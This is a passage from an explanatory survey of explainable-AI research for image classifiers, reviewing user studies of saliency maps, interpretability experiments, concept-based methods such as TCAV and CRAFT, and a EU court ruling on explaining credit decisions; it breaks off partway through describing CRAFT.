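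Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, came closer to testing whether people could predict the model. They gave 166 graduates in information and communication technology maps from Grad-CAM, Guided Backprop or LIME, which scores patches of an image. For each of 12 ImageNet categories, participants saw three photographs with maps. They then estimated what percentage of the category's images the classifier labelled correctly, and predicted which of six further photographs it would get right.

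Grad-CAM's users did best. Their estimates were off by 18.1 points on average, compared with 20.3 for Guided Backprop and 21.3 for LIME. They also mispredicted 37% of the further photographs, compared with 39% for Guided Backprop and 40% for LIME, though only the difference from LIME was significant. These error rates are not far below the 50% expected from guessing. Because the study had no group without explanations, it cannot show whether any of the maps helped. Grad-CAM may also have had an unfair advantage, because its maps lay on top of a clearly visible photograph, while the photograph was faint behind LIME's maps and absent behind Guided Backprop's.

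Participants' ratings did not reveal these differences. Trust and satisfaction were about the same for all three methods.

A different method, Guided Backprop, scored best on four of the seven automated metrics: deletion, monotonicity (another fidelity metric), one of two measures of simplicity, and overlap with the object. The fidelity metrics gave conflicting results, since Grad-CAM scored best on insertion.

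Kares and colleagues also asked whether, within each method, people did better on the categories whose maps had better scores. With Guided Backprop and LIME, people's estimates were more accurate for categories whose maps had better deletion scores. With Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop, estimates were more accurate for categories whose maps overlapped better with the object. Some other results were the opposite. With LIME, for example, estimates were less accurate for categories whose maps had better insertion scores.

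A metric might therefore help to sort the maps of a single method even if it cannot show which method is best for people. But the evidence for this is weak. Each metric had only 12 values per method, one for each category, so anything else that made a category easy to judge could have produced the same pattern. The researchers also ran 21 of these tests, and about one would be expected to look significant by chance.

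Kares and colleagues suggest, based on its scores, that Guided Backprop may suit audits and other uses where fidelity matters most, although they note that other studies rank Grad-CAM higher. But Guided Backprop's record in the sanity checks is disputed, so an auditor would first need to confirm that its maps change when the classifier does, which a good deletion score doesn't establish.

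## Why highlighted pixels do not identify a concept

Attribution maps score pixels, but people reason about things like pointed ears, thick fur and snow, so the reader has to work out which property of a highlighted region mattered. In Colin and colleagues' study, maps tended to help less when the regions they highlighted looked alike, which points to the difficulty of this step.

### From pixels to properties

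Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, contrast two extremes of data: tables, in which each column, such as age or number of past strokes, means something by itself, and images, in which a single pixel does not. A light grey pixel may belong to fur, snow or a concrete wall, and only a pattern of many pixels can show an ear.

Even a recognisable region leaves the question open, because an ear has a shape, a size, a colour and a texture all at once. Suppose a classifier answers "husky" for a dog with a pointed ear covered in thick fur. Hiding the ear behind a grey square takes the probability of "husky" from 1 to 0, so an occlusion map gives the ear a score of 1. At least four rules would produce exactly this map:

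| The classifier answers "husky" if | Pointed ear, thick fur (original) | Pointed ear, thin fur | Rounded ear, thick fur |
|---|---|---|---|
| the ear is pointed | husky | husky | other |
| the ear has thick fur | husky | other | husky |
| both are true | husky | other | other |
| either is true | husky | husky | husky |

The map is accurate under all four rules, since hiding the ear changes the answer. But the rules give every possible pair of answers for the two new photographs, so a reader who knows only that the ear matters cannot rule out any pair.

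If the high scores on a sharper map follow the ear's outline, shape becomes a likelier cause than texture. But the colour contrast between the fur and the background along that outline could also explain the scores. Many maps also lack this much detail. One cell of a Grad-CAM map can cover most of a small ear. Simonyan and colleagues' gradient maps keep only the largest of the gradients for a pixel's three colour channels, so they don't show which colour mattered.

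Rudin grants that saliency maps can be useful for finding the parts of an image that a classifier ignores. For the parts it does use, the maps show where they are but not how the classifier uses them.

### A picture and its caption

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested people on a problem that should be easier, because the two possible causes lie in different parts of the image. They wrote a caption, such as "cab", at the bottom of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on captions of varying reliability. For one network the caption always named the object, for another it was always a random word, and the other two were in between.

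A network could learn to use the object, the caption or both. To find out which, the researchers tested each network on photographs without captions. A network that still did well must have been relying on the object.

The human test used only the networks with fully reliable captions and those with fully random captions. Each of 50 online workers judged one network in six tasks, one for each combination of the three categories and two kinds of map, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, they looked at four images with their maps, then rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network, each on a 10-point scale. They also rated how confident they were.

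The maps correctly conveyed whether the object or the caption mattered more to a network only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In more than half of the conditions, people either saw no significant difference between the two or rated the wrong one higher. For cabs, both networks relied mainly on the object, but people rated the caption higher for one network and saw no difference for the other. Whenever one kind of map led people to the right conclusion, the other kind did not, although both explained the same network. People were very confident in wrong answers about as often as in right ones.

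This result does not show whether people can tell which property of a highlighted region matters to the model, because the caption and the cab were in different places. People had to compare amounts, such as a small strip of bright letters against a large area of scattered highlights, which is hard to do by eye. The maps may also have been inaccurate. Kim and colleagues do not report checking separately whether the summed scores favoured the right part of the image.

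TCAV scores named concepts instead of pixels, and its scores closely matched the results on photographs without captions. A later review, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022), states that people who saw these scores almost always identified the right cause. The original TCAV paper describes no such test with people.

### Semantic match

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic match*, offer a way to check what a highlighted region stands for. Someone who looks at a highlighted ear and thinks "pointed ear" has translated a grid of numbers into a concept. The explanation and the concept match if they apply in the same cases, which gives a test with two questions:

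1. Does the reader's interpretation hold for every input and output that produces a similar map?
2. Does every input and output for which the interpretation holds produce a similar map?

In one example, the map for a picture of a dog seems to highlight the tail. To test this interpretation, a researcher would collect images with similar maps and check whether the maps all highlight tails. The researcher would also collect pictures of animals with tails and check whether their maps are similar. These pictures should include other animals, such as panthers, because a classifier may use the same feature for several categories.

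The ear example shows why the test needs both questions. The interpretation being tested is that a highlighted ear means a pointed ear. A classifier that uses only the shape passes both questions, and one that uses only the fur fails both. If the classifier requires both a pointed ear and thick fur, every ear it highlights is pointed, but it doesn't highlight pointed ears with thin fur, so it fails only question 2. If either property is enough, it highlights all pointed ears but also some rounded ones, so it fails only question 1.

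The test can separate the four rules only if the photographs include pointed ears with thin fur and rounded ears with thick fur. If pointed ears always come with thick fur and rounded ears with thin fur, all four rules pass. Real collections may well have this problem, because breeds differ in many ways at once. A researcher could edit photographs to separate the properties, but could then just run the classifier on the edited photographs and check its answers. The map would still be useful for suggesting which part to edit.

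Rudin's best-known example of mismatch shows a photograph of a husky with two maps from the same classifier, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". Anyone who saw only the husky map would probably conclude that the classifier had recognised the dog's snout and paw. But the flute map highlights almost the same places, and a dog's snout is no evidence of a flute, so the interpretation fails on question 1.

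Rudin also criticises researchers for showing only the map for the correct category when they demonstrate their methods. If the maps for all categories look alike, the map for the correct category seems reassuring even when the classifier is always wrong.

The example shows that a sensible-looking highlight is weak evidence that the classifier recognised what the reader recognises. A single photograph can't show how common this problem is, though, and some methods, such as Grad-CAM, can produce clearly different maps for different categories. Side-by-side maps can also look more alike than they are if software scales each one to its own brightest point, because the map for a category with almost no probability can then look as bright as the map for the predicted category.

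Cinà and colleagues argue that critics have wrongly extended this problem from images to all kinds of data. In a hospital record, the column for systolic blood pressure has a fixed meaning, and a clinician can learn something from a value of 180 even without the other columns. If a risk model's explanation gives that column the highest score, the clinician knows what the score refers to. They can then question it, for example because the high reading is a side effect of a drug they prescribed. The paper's example is Pacmed Critical, a tool that predicts complications after intensive care and lists the factors that raise or lower each patient's risk. Cinà was affiliated with the company that makes it.

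This defence applies only to single columns. Two kidney measurements together can indicate a stage of kidney damage, but separate scores for each would not show that the model had used the combination. Even when a feature is clearly named, its score doesn't show how changing the feature would affect the output, since the score can be negative when raising the feature would raise the output.

### What readers supply themselves

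People still draw conclusions from maps that leave the property open. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that they do so by projecting their own reasoning onto the AI. Without an explanation, people expect the AI to give the answer they would give. When they see a map, they compare it with the region they would have marked themselves for each possible answer, and they shift towards the answer whose region looks more like the map. As a formula:

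P(c | e, x) ∝ P(c | x) × exp[−λ(1 − sim(e, e_c))]

P(c | x) is the probability that a person predicts answer c for image x without a map. The map is e, and e_c is the region the person would mark for c. The similarity, sim, runs from 0 to 1, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose that 70% of people expect an AI to label a picture "toaster" and 30% expect "quill". The map has a similarity of 0.2 to the region they would mark for a toaster and 0.8 to the region they would mark for a quill. If λ is 3, the formula predicts that 72% will expect "quill" after seeing the map.

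Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 photographs. The classifier had labelled 30 of them correctly and 59 incorrectly. For each photograph, people were given the true label and a wrong one, and chose which the classifier had given. Of these people, 41 saw no maps and 46 saw a map of the regions that had influenced the classifier. Other participants drew the regions they considered important for each label. Yang and colleagues used these drawings and the answers of the group without maps to determine everything in the formula except λ.

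The group without maps chose the true label 73% of the time, although the classifier had chosen it for only about a third of the photographs. People with maps were about 14 percentage points better at predicting the classifier's mistakes and about 3 points worse at predicting its correct answers. The maps explained the answer that people were trying to predict, so they may have revealed it.

Across the photographs, the accuracy that the theory predicted for people correlated at 0.86 with their actual accuracy. However, the formula starts from what other people answered for the same photographs without maps, and that alone could produce much of the correlation. This was also the only analysis that Yang and colleagues had not registered in advance. Better evidence comes from a registered comparison, in which the full formula predicted people's answers significantly better than a version that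 ignored the maps.

Under the formula, if a person would mark the same region for two similar categories, the two similarities are equal and the map does not change their prediction. Someone who would point to the face for both a kit fox and a red fox learns nothing from a highlighted face, which fits Colin and colleagues' results. The formula fits less well with their results for huskies and wolves, where people learned, over a series of examples, from maps that highlighted snow. Most people would mark the animal for either label, so under the formula these maps should not affect their predictions. The theory describes how a person responds to one map and doesn't cover learning a rule from many.

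In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) prove that an explanation can help someone who has no ideas of their own about a task to predict the model's answer. But once that person has seen the answer, the explanation cannot help them judge whether it is right. The explanation comes from the model alone, so it contains no information about the truth beyond what the model has. Chen and colleagues also assume that the model's answer is already its best guess, so a person who knows nothing about the task can do no better than accept it.

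One illustration is an alien who knows no human language and works with a model that sorts texts by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien learns that this string of characters goes with the answer "sports" and can use it to predict the model's answers for other texts. But the alien doesn't know whether a text about basketball belongs under sports.

Even the prediction would be harder with photographs, because the highlighted pixels of an ear never recur exactly, whereas the word "basketball" is always spelled the same way. To apply what the map showed to the next photograph, the alien would need some idea of what makes two ears alike, and it would reach different answers depending on whether it compared their shape or their fur.

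People who have ideas about a task can use them to spot a model that relies on something irrelevant or uses a relevant feature in the wrong direction. Chen and colleagues showed the influence of such ideas by asking 242 people to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw the person's age and education, an AI's prediction, and which of the two features the AI had supposedly relied on. The researchers had invented the AI, and half of its predictions went against the common belief that education matters more than age. Participants agreed with it 54% of the time. When the researchers renamed the features "A" and "B" so that nobody could have an opinion about them, agreement rose to 71%.

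Of the participants who saw the real names, 70 believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. When a prediction fitted these beliefs, they agreed with it 91% of the time if the screen highlighted education and 84% if it highlighted age. The predictions were the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the highlighted feature. Highlighting education made the AI more convincing but gave people no true information about a model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not test their theorems directly.

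Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, found that people were remarkably tolerant of bad maps. Their 1,058 participants guessed people's ages from photographs. Most saw a neural network's guess first, and some also saw one of three kinds of map:

- a sound map, made with Integrated Gradients from the network that had made the guess
- a spurious map, from a different network that had learned to use the brightness of the background, which the researchers had linked to age in its training photographs
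- a random map of blobs near the edge of the photograph, unrelated to any network

The network's guesses came from the same model in every group. Afterwards, participants who had seen maps rated how understandable and reasonable they were.

| Shown with the photograph | Average error in years | Rating of the maps (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 | |
| The network's guess | 8.4 | |
| Guess and sound map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
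| Guess and spurious map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Guess and random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

Seeing the network's guess helped, but adding any of the maps did not significantly change people's accuracy or how closely they followed the guess. The study was large enough that it would probably have detected a difference of one year, but it could have missed smaller effects.

Some participants noticed that the maps were wrong. One wrote that the AI had done a poor job of recognising the face, but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". People who can check a guess against their own impression of a face have little need for a map. The results might have been different if participants had had to predict the network's guesses.

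Chu and colleagues also summarized the maps in words, after going through 200 of them by hand and noting which regions stood out. One group saw this short summary and a few sample maps, but no maps of the photographs they were judging and no guesses from the network. The summary listed the areas around the eyes and lines anywhere on the face as most important, followed by the mouth and nose. This help reduced people's error by 1.2 years compared with having no help, while individual maps without the network's guess had a small effect that was not significant. The word "lines" identifies a property of the skin, whereas highlighting a patch of skin does not show which of its properties mattered. However, the summary may have worked simply because it is good advice for judging someone's age, regardless of what the network does.

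### Which question the map answers

Readers also have to guess which question a map answers. "Why a husky?" could mean "why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" or "why a dog and not a cat?" *Rethinking Saliency Maps* classifies maps by whether they compare the predicted category with an alternative, and by whether they concern a narrow category such as huskies or a group such as dogs. A map that highlights fur texture may explain what separates a husky from a shih-tzu, but it is irrelevant to what separates a dog from a cat, so a reader with the second question in mind can misread the map even when it is accurate.

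A calculation shows how far the answers can differ. Let b measure how much a picture looks like a dog's body, and t how much the fur looks like a husky's. Suppose the classifier's score is 2b + t for "husky" and 2b − t for "shih-tzu". Both b and t are 1 in the photograph and 0 in the reference input.

| Question | Output to explain | Score for body | Score for fur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why a husky? | 2b + t | 2 | 1 |
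| Why a husky and not a shih-tzu? | (2b + t) − (2b − t) = 2t | 0 | 2 |

The body contributes most to the score for "husky", but it contributes just as much to the score for "shih-tzu", so it cancels out when the two scores are compared. Because Integrated Gradients and SHAP are linear, subtracting one category's map from the other's gives this comparison directly. Subtraction might also reveal a difference between the maps for "husky" and "flute" that viewers miss, as long as neither map has been rescaled.

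*Rethinking Saliency Maps* tests maps that compare two categories by blackening the highest-scored pixels step by step and tracking the gap between the two categories' probabilities, whereas the ordinary deletion test tracks only one category's probability. It adds three similar measures for questions about groups, such as why the model classified an image as a sports car and not some other car. Of the ten attribution methods it compares, Iterated Integrated Attributions, which some of the same researchers had developed, came first on all four measures.

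The paper also concludes that groups are easier to explain than single categories, because maps score higher on two of the group measures. But each measure has its own formula, so the scores are not directly comparable. The tests involved no human readers, so they can't show whether people understand a classifier better when the map fits their question. A map that compares two categories also doesn't identify the property that distinguishes them. If the ear distinguishes a husky from a shih-tzu, the map will highlight the ear, but the reader must still decide whether its shape or its fur matters.

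### When location is enough

Defenders of attribution maps can reply that people often don't need to know the property. If the maps consistently highlight the snow behind an animal, a developer learns that the classifier is not using the animal and can reject it without knowing whether it responds to the snow's whiteness or texture. In Colin and colleagues' study, maps helped people most with this kind of bias.

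A follow-up to the work on semantic match gives this reply some support. Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, warn that people tend to see what they expect in a map. Their method replaces inspection by eye with hypotheses that a computer can check over many inputs, such as "at least 10% of the total score lies inside the box around this object".

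One experiment compared two copies of the language model BERT, both fine-tuned to find the answers to questions in a passage of text. One copy was trained only on passages with the answer in the first sentence, and the other on passages with answers spread throughout. The first sentence typically received about half of the total SHAP score in the biased copy, compared with about 10% in the other. A reader can detect the bias from this difference without knowing which words in the sentence mattered or why.

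Cinà and colleagues' experiment with pictures is harder to interpret. A network classified the red shape in each picture as big or small relative to the other shapes, with 91.5% accuracy. The correct answer depends only on the areas of the red shape, the largest shape and the smallest shape. Yet these three shapes together tended to receive less than half of the total SHAP score, and the researchers conclude that the network relied on spurious correlations.

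That may be true, but the scores don't prove it. A network has to compare all the shapes to find the largest and the smallest. SHAP also measures what each part adds when other parts are missing, and without the largest shape, the next largest takes its place. SHAP could therefore give the remaining shapes some credit even if the network were perfect. The paper acknowledges that its method also assumes the maps are faithful.

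In the caption experiment, the caption and the object were in separate places, so the location of the highlighted pixels could in principle have shown which mattered more, but people still could not tell. Adding up the scores inside and outside the caption would have removed the need to judge by eye, although the result would only have been as good as the scores.

Knowing where the important pixels are also helps less in predicting a classifier's output than knowing which concept it uses. Suppose a person has learned from attribution maps that a classifier relies on the background. Given a photograph of a husky on white sand, they still cannot predict whether the classifier will output "wolf", because that depends on whether it responds to whiteness, the texture of snow or the absence of grass. A map would highlight the same area in each case.

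## How much of an explanation a person can take in

An attribution map of a 224-by-224 photograph holds 50,176 scores, which would take almost 14 hours to read at one per second. But people see a bright patch over the snow as one thing, so a visually simple map can be easy to read. Readers can't take this shortcut when they have to combine the parts of an explanation, such as a list of weighted features, which can overwhelm them even when every entry is accurate and clearly named.

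### When the explanation is the whole model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, removed any doubt about fidelity by showing people the model itself. It was a linear model that predicted apartment prices on the Upper West Side of New York, and its simpler version used two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

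The longer version kept these numbers and added six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. The two versions were almost equally accurate, and their predictions for the ordinary apartments in the study were identical when rounded to the nearest $100,000.

In the first experiment, 998 people saw one of the two versions of the model, either with its weights on the screen or as a black box. Another 252 had no model. After practicing on ten apartments, the people with a model guessed what it would predict for each of twelve new apartments, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

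People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output best. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, behind even those who saw no weights. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, but a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result. Anyone with a calculator could have worked out the eight-feature model's prediction exactly, but most people probably estimated, and the extra numbers may have made it harder to use what they had learned from the examples. The number of features may not be the only cause, since the eight-feature model also gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, which could have confused people.

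The visible weights also made people worse at correcting a mistake. A 726-square-foot test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the two-feature formula overpriced it at $1,516,000 because each bathroom added $350,000. People who could see the weights stayed closer to that price than people with a black box did. On ordinary apartments, following the model would have improved people's estimates, but those who could see the two-feature model's weights followed it no more closely than those with the eight-feature black box.

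Two further experiments examined the mistake people had missed. When 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, showing them the weights no longer made a difference. In the last experiment, 800 people used the two-feature model, and some were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Showing the weights made people worse at catching the mistake without the warning, but had no significant effect with it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights overloaded people and made them overlook the odd layout. But the display contained only two weights and a constant, which is not much information. Seeing the calculation may also make its result look justified, and the warning would have counteracted that too.

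### Which kinds of complexity slow readers down

An explanation can grow by adding rules, lengthening them or introducing new terms. The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, and that one item can be a group of smaller ones. The letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. This suggests that naming a recurring combination should make a long explanation easier to use.

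Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, found the opposite. They wrote if-then rules about which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The rules stayed on the screen while people predicted a recommendation, checked one, or judged whether changing one fact about the alien would affect whether a recommendation was right. They analyzed data from 367 online workers.

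In some versions, a combination of conditions had its own name. For the wolf classifier, this would be like defining "alpine" as "snow or bare rock" and then writing "if alpine and pointed ears, then wolf". Other versions wrote the combination out in full each time. The table gives the estimated extra time for a correct answer:

| Change to the rules | Foods | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
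| One more term in each line's conclusion | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | 7.9 seconds | 13.0 seconds |
| One more repetition of each condition | 0.9 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

Introducing new concepts and naming them each had a significant effect in both settings. Longer rules had a significant effect in only one setting, and repetition had none in either. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. The result counts against explanations that need a glossary, but not against those that use concepts readers already know, such as "snow".

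None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. The instructions put accuracy before speed, and the analysis excluded people who failed the practice questions, so any difficulty probably showed up as extra time. A hurried reader might make mistakes instead. Questions about a changed fact took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer than plain predictions, and people generally got more of them wrong. This matters because people often want an explanation to find out what would change the result.

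### How many concepts people can use

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested explanations of a classifier that names the scene in a photograph. Each explanation was a list of weighted concepts. A bed, for instance, might count towards "bedroom". Participants marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts they could see in a photograph, and the software added up the weights for four possible scenes. A comparison group saw ten example photographs for each scene instead. The study had 125 participants, recruited online.

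| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognised | Correct predictions of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 11.6 seconds | | 60.0% |

For the three concept groups, each person's prediction was the scene that scored highest given the concepts they had marked. The researchers used only photographs for which correct marks would have led to the model's answer, so every wrong prediction in these groups came from people marking concepts incorrectly, not from an unfaithful explanation.

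Participants took more than twice as long with 32 concepts as with 8, and they were no more accurate. The differences in accuracy were small compared with the variation between participants, so the study doesn't show that concepts worked better than example photographs.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts. The exact limit rests largely on what people said they preferred, because nobody had to recognise more than 32. When participants saw how closely explanations of different sizes matched the model, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64. Some existing methods draw on a collection of 1,197 concepts. At the pace of the 32-concept group, checking one photograph for all of them would take about 29 minutes.

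Many of the available concepts are also hard for a classifier to learn. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect each concept and scored them by average precision, which is higher when pictures that contain the concept rank above those that don't. The median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for the scenes they were meant to explain. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five concepts that counted most towards it ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" down to 9.6% for "screen door". A network seems unlikely to recognise bathrooms by their screen doors if the doors are harder to detect than the bathrooms. The study didn't test whether people have trouble with the same concepts.

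### What a shorter explanation leaves out

Shortening an explanation makes it easier to use but usually less faithful. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "wolf" exactly when it contains snow and an animal with a long muzzle or pointed ears. The shorter explanation "if there is snow, the label is 'wolf'" fails for a pug in the snow, which has neither feature. If one photograph in a hundred shows such an animal in snow, the shorter explanation is right 99% of the time but wrong for every pug in the snow.

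*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves that an explanation simpler than the model must differ from the model's output on at least one input. The proof measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which here is the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as the model for every input. If a simpler explanation matched the model on every input, the model would have a program shorter than its shortest one, which is impossible.

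The theorem does not establish how often the explanation is wrong, and the errors might occur only on pictures that nobody will ever take. It also concerns a model's behavior, regardless of how many weights the model has. A network with 50 million weights that had learned only the snow rule would have a short, exact explanation.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *UFO*, try to measure the loss for image classifiers. UFO is a method that builds an explanation in two steps. One function turns the network's internal features into scores for concepts, and another combines those scores into a prediction of the network's output. The method chooses both functions, and the concepts to use, by making this sum as small as possible:

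λ₁ × L_mimic + λ₂ × L_align

L_mimic is the gap between the explanation's output and the network's, so a small value means high fidelity. L_align is the gap between the concept scores and the labels people gave the pictures. Penalizing this gap keeps the "bed" score tied to beds. The two λs set how much each gap counts. To keep the explanation understandable, the user limits the number of concepts and chooses whether to record each one as any number, a probability, or a yes or no.

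The main experiments fixed the number of concepts at 16 or 32 and varied how much detail each concept carried. They covered three models, which sorted scenes into 2, 16 or 365 categories. When the explanations had to match the models' full outputs, the average gaps were 0.93, 1.26 and 2.20 if concepts could take any numerical value, and 4.20, 2.95 and 4.12 if they could only be yes or no.

Some of the extra fidelity comes from information that the reader cannot see. As Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge, an unrestricted score for "bed" may also reflect lamps, curtains or something nobody has labelled. Restricting the score to yes or no removes this hidden information, but it also removes useful detail.

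Not all of the paper's results support its conclusion that making explanations more understandable makes them less faithful. With two categories, recording concepts as probabilities gave a larger gap (6.79) than recording them as yes or no. When the explanations only had to reproduce the model's chosen category, unrestricted numbers gave the largest gap for that model, 15.08. That comparison is less informative because the paper measures the gap on the full output, which those explanations were not built to match. The paper also does not test which version people find easier.

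Simplifying an explanation can change which concepts it includes as well as how much detail it gives, so a reader who asks for a simpler version may get a different account of the model. With yes-or-no concepts, the three most important for "bedroom" were "bed", "building" (which counted against it) and "pillow" when the explanation had to match the model's full output, but "cap", "buffet" and "saucepan" when it only had to match the chosen category. Across settings, explanations of the same category typically shared only one or two of their ten most important concepts.

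### Models that are simple to begin with

The loss arises because the explanation is simpler than the model. Rudin proposes using a model so simple that it is its own explanation, which is then both short and exact. The apartment study shows that this is sometimes possible, since dropping six of the model's eight features barely affected its accuracy, and people predicted the two-feature version best. They still failed to correct its absurd price for the apartment with three bathrooms, so an exact and readable model doesn't guarantee that people will supervise it well.

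Some tasks are too complicated for this remedy. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four things cannot all hold at once: a complex task, good performance, an explanation people can understand, and complete fidelity. Leaving out small terms, their inequality is:

average log perplexity + length of the exact explanation ≥ average complexity of the right output, given the input

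Perplexity is high when a model gives the correct outputs low probability, so lower perplexity means better performance. The complexity on the right is the length of the shortest program that turns the input into the correct output. If that program is long, either the model performs badly or its exact explanation is long. A short explanation can still be hard to follow, but nobody can follow a very long one, so the proof only has to consider length.

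The inequality matters for chatbots and image generators, whose outputs can be long and intricate. It barely constrains an image classifier, because naming one of 1,000 categories takes only about 10 bits, however complicated the photograph is. The right-hand side therefore stays small, and the theorem doesn't rule out a classifier that is accurate, simple and exactly explained. It doesn't show that one exists either, and a short rule that works directly on pixels seems unlikely.

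Some image classifiers compare parts of a photograph with stored examples, called prototypes, and base their answer on the similarities. In *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers*, people tried to predict the decisions of five such models from the models' own explanations. They were correct 96% of the time for ProtoPNet and between 85% and 93% for three others, but only 49% for ProtoPool, in which one prototype can belong to several categories. People can therefore struggle to predict a model's decisions even when it was designed to be interpretable. The high scores also call for caution, because people saw the explanation of the decision they were predicting and may have read the answer off it.

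### A complex formula and its reader

The right length for an explanation also depends on who reads it. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect developers looking for a fault to accept a longer explanation than laypeople would if it matches the model more closely. This is plausible, but their participants knew little about machine learning, and the apartment study also used laypeople. Neither study compared how much experts and laypeople could take in from the same explanation.

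In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22, also known as *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what explanation a customer can demand of an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone company had refused CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet's only explanation was that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and the score it sent her suggested very good credit.

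An expert appointed by a Vienna court concluded that CK should receive the mathematical formula, her data and the value assigned to each factor. The company would also have to list scores it had calculated in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that merely handing over such a formula is not an intelligible explanation. A company also cannot avoid its duty to explain by pointing out how complicated its calculations are.

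A simple but false explanation would not be enough either, but it may be possible to explain a single decision both accurately and understandably. CK needed to understand and contest one decision, and the court suggested that telling her how different data would have affected the result could be enough. Rao argues that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error, but that argument concerns explanations that reproduce a model's behaviour.

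A statement such as "with a different address, you would have passed" can be short and exactly true of a very complicated model, because it covers only one change to one case. It would not tell CK what would happen if her age changed too. The full formula can still matter to other readers. A company that says the information contains trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

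## Explaining a model through concepts instead of pixels

When a pixel attribution map highlights an ear, the reader still has to work out whether its shape or its fur mattered. Concept-based explanations are meant to remove that step by scoring properties such as "pointed ear" or "snow" directly. Some methods test concepts that the user supplies, while others look for recurring patterns inside the network. Both use activations, the numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next.

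### TCAV: testing a concept the user supplies

TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, is the method that Kim and colleagues compared with attribution maps in their caption experiment. It measures how sensitive a category's score is to a concept. A user who suspects that the wolf classifier relies on snow would take these steps:

1. Collect photographs that contain snow and a second set of random photographs. Kim and colleagues sometimes needed only 30 pictures of a concept.
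2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer. Each photograph becomes a point in a space with one dimension per activation.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the snow points from the random points. The direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the snow side, is the concept activation vector, v.
4. For each photograph of a wolf, calculate how fast the score for "wolf" changes as the activations move in the direction of v.
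5. Count the share of wolf photographs for which this rate is positive. That share is the TCAV score.

The rate in step 4 is a slope, like the gradient of a pixel, but it runs along v:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

a(x) is the layer's activations for photograph x, and h is the rest of the network, from that layer to the "wolf" score. Suppose the layer has only two activations and v is (0.6, 0.8). If the slopes of h at one photograph are (2, −1), then S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a little more "snow" raises the score. If the slopes at another photograph are (1, −1), S is −0.2. If S is positive for 80 of 100 wolf photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8.

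The score depends only on the sign of a concept's effect in each photograph, so a concept that raises the output slightly in every photograph scores 1, while one that raises it enormously in half of them scores 0.5. Like any gradient, S also misses effects that have levelled off.

Random photographs also produce a direction, so one high score means little. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random photographs, and accept a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. In one layer of a standard network, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this check, while "striped" passed it.

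A developer might use the scores to investigate a model's errors. A network that graded photographs of the retina for diabetic damage often graded mild cases as moderate. For the mild grade, TCAV gave a high score to a type of aneurysm more typical of moderate cases. The doctor Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to have the model give that sign less weight. A heatmap could have shown where the aneurysm was, but she would have had to recognise it herself in each photograph.

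### CRAFT: finding concepts without labels

TCAV needs someone to think of the concept and find pictures of it. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *CRAFT*, removed both requirements. Their method starts from the pictures that the classifier assigned to one category, including those it got wrong, because the aim is to explain the classifier and not the correct labels. It then proceeds as follows:

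1. Cut the pictures into crops and record the activations of each crop. The result is a table A with one row per crop and one column per activation.
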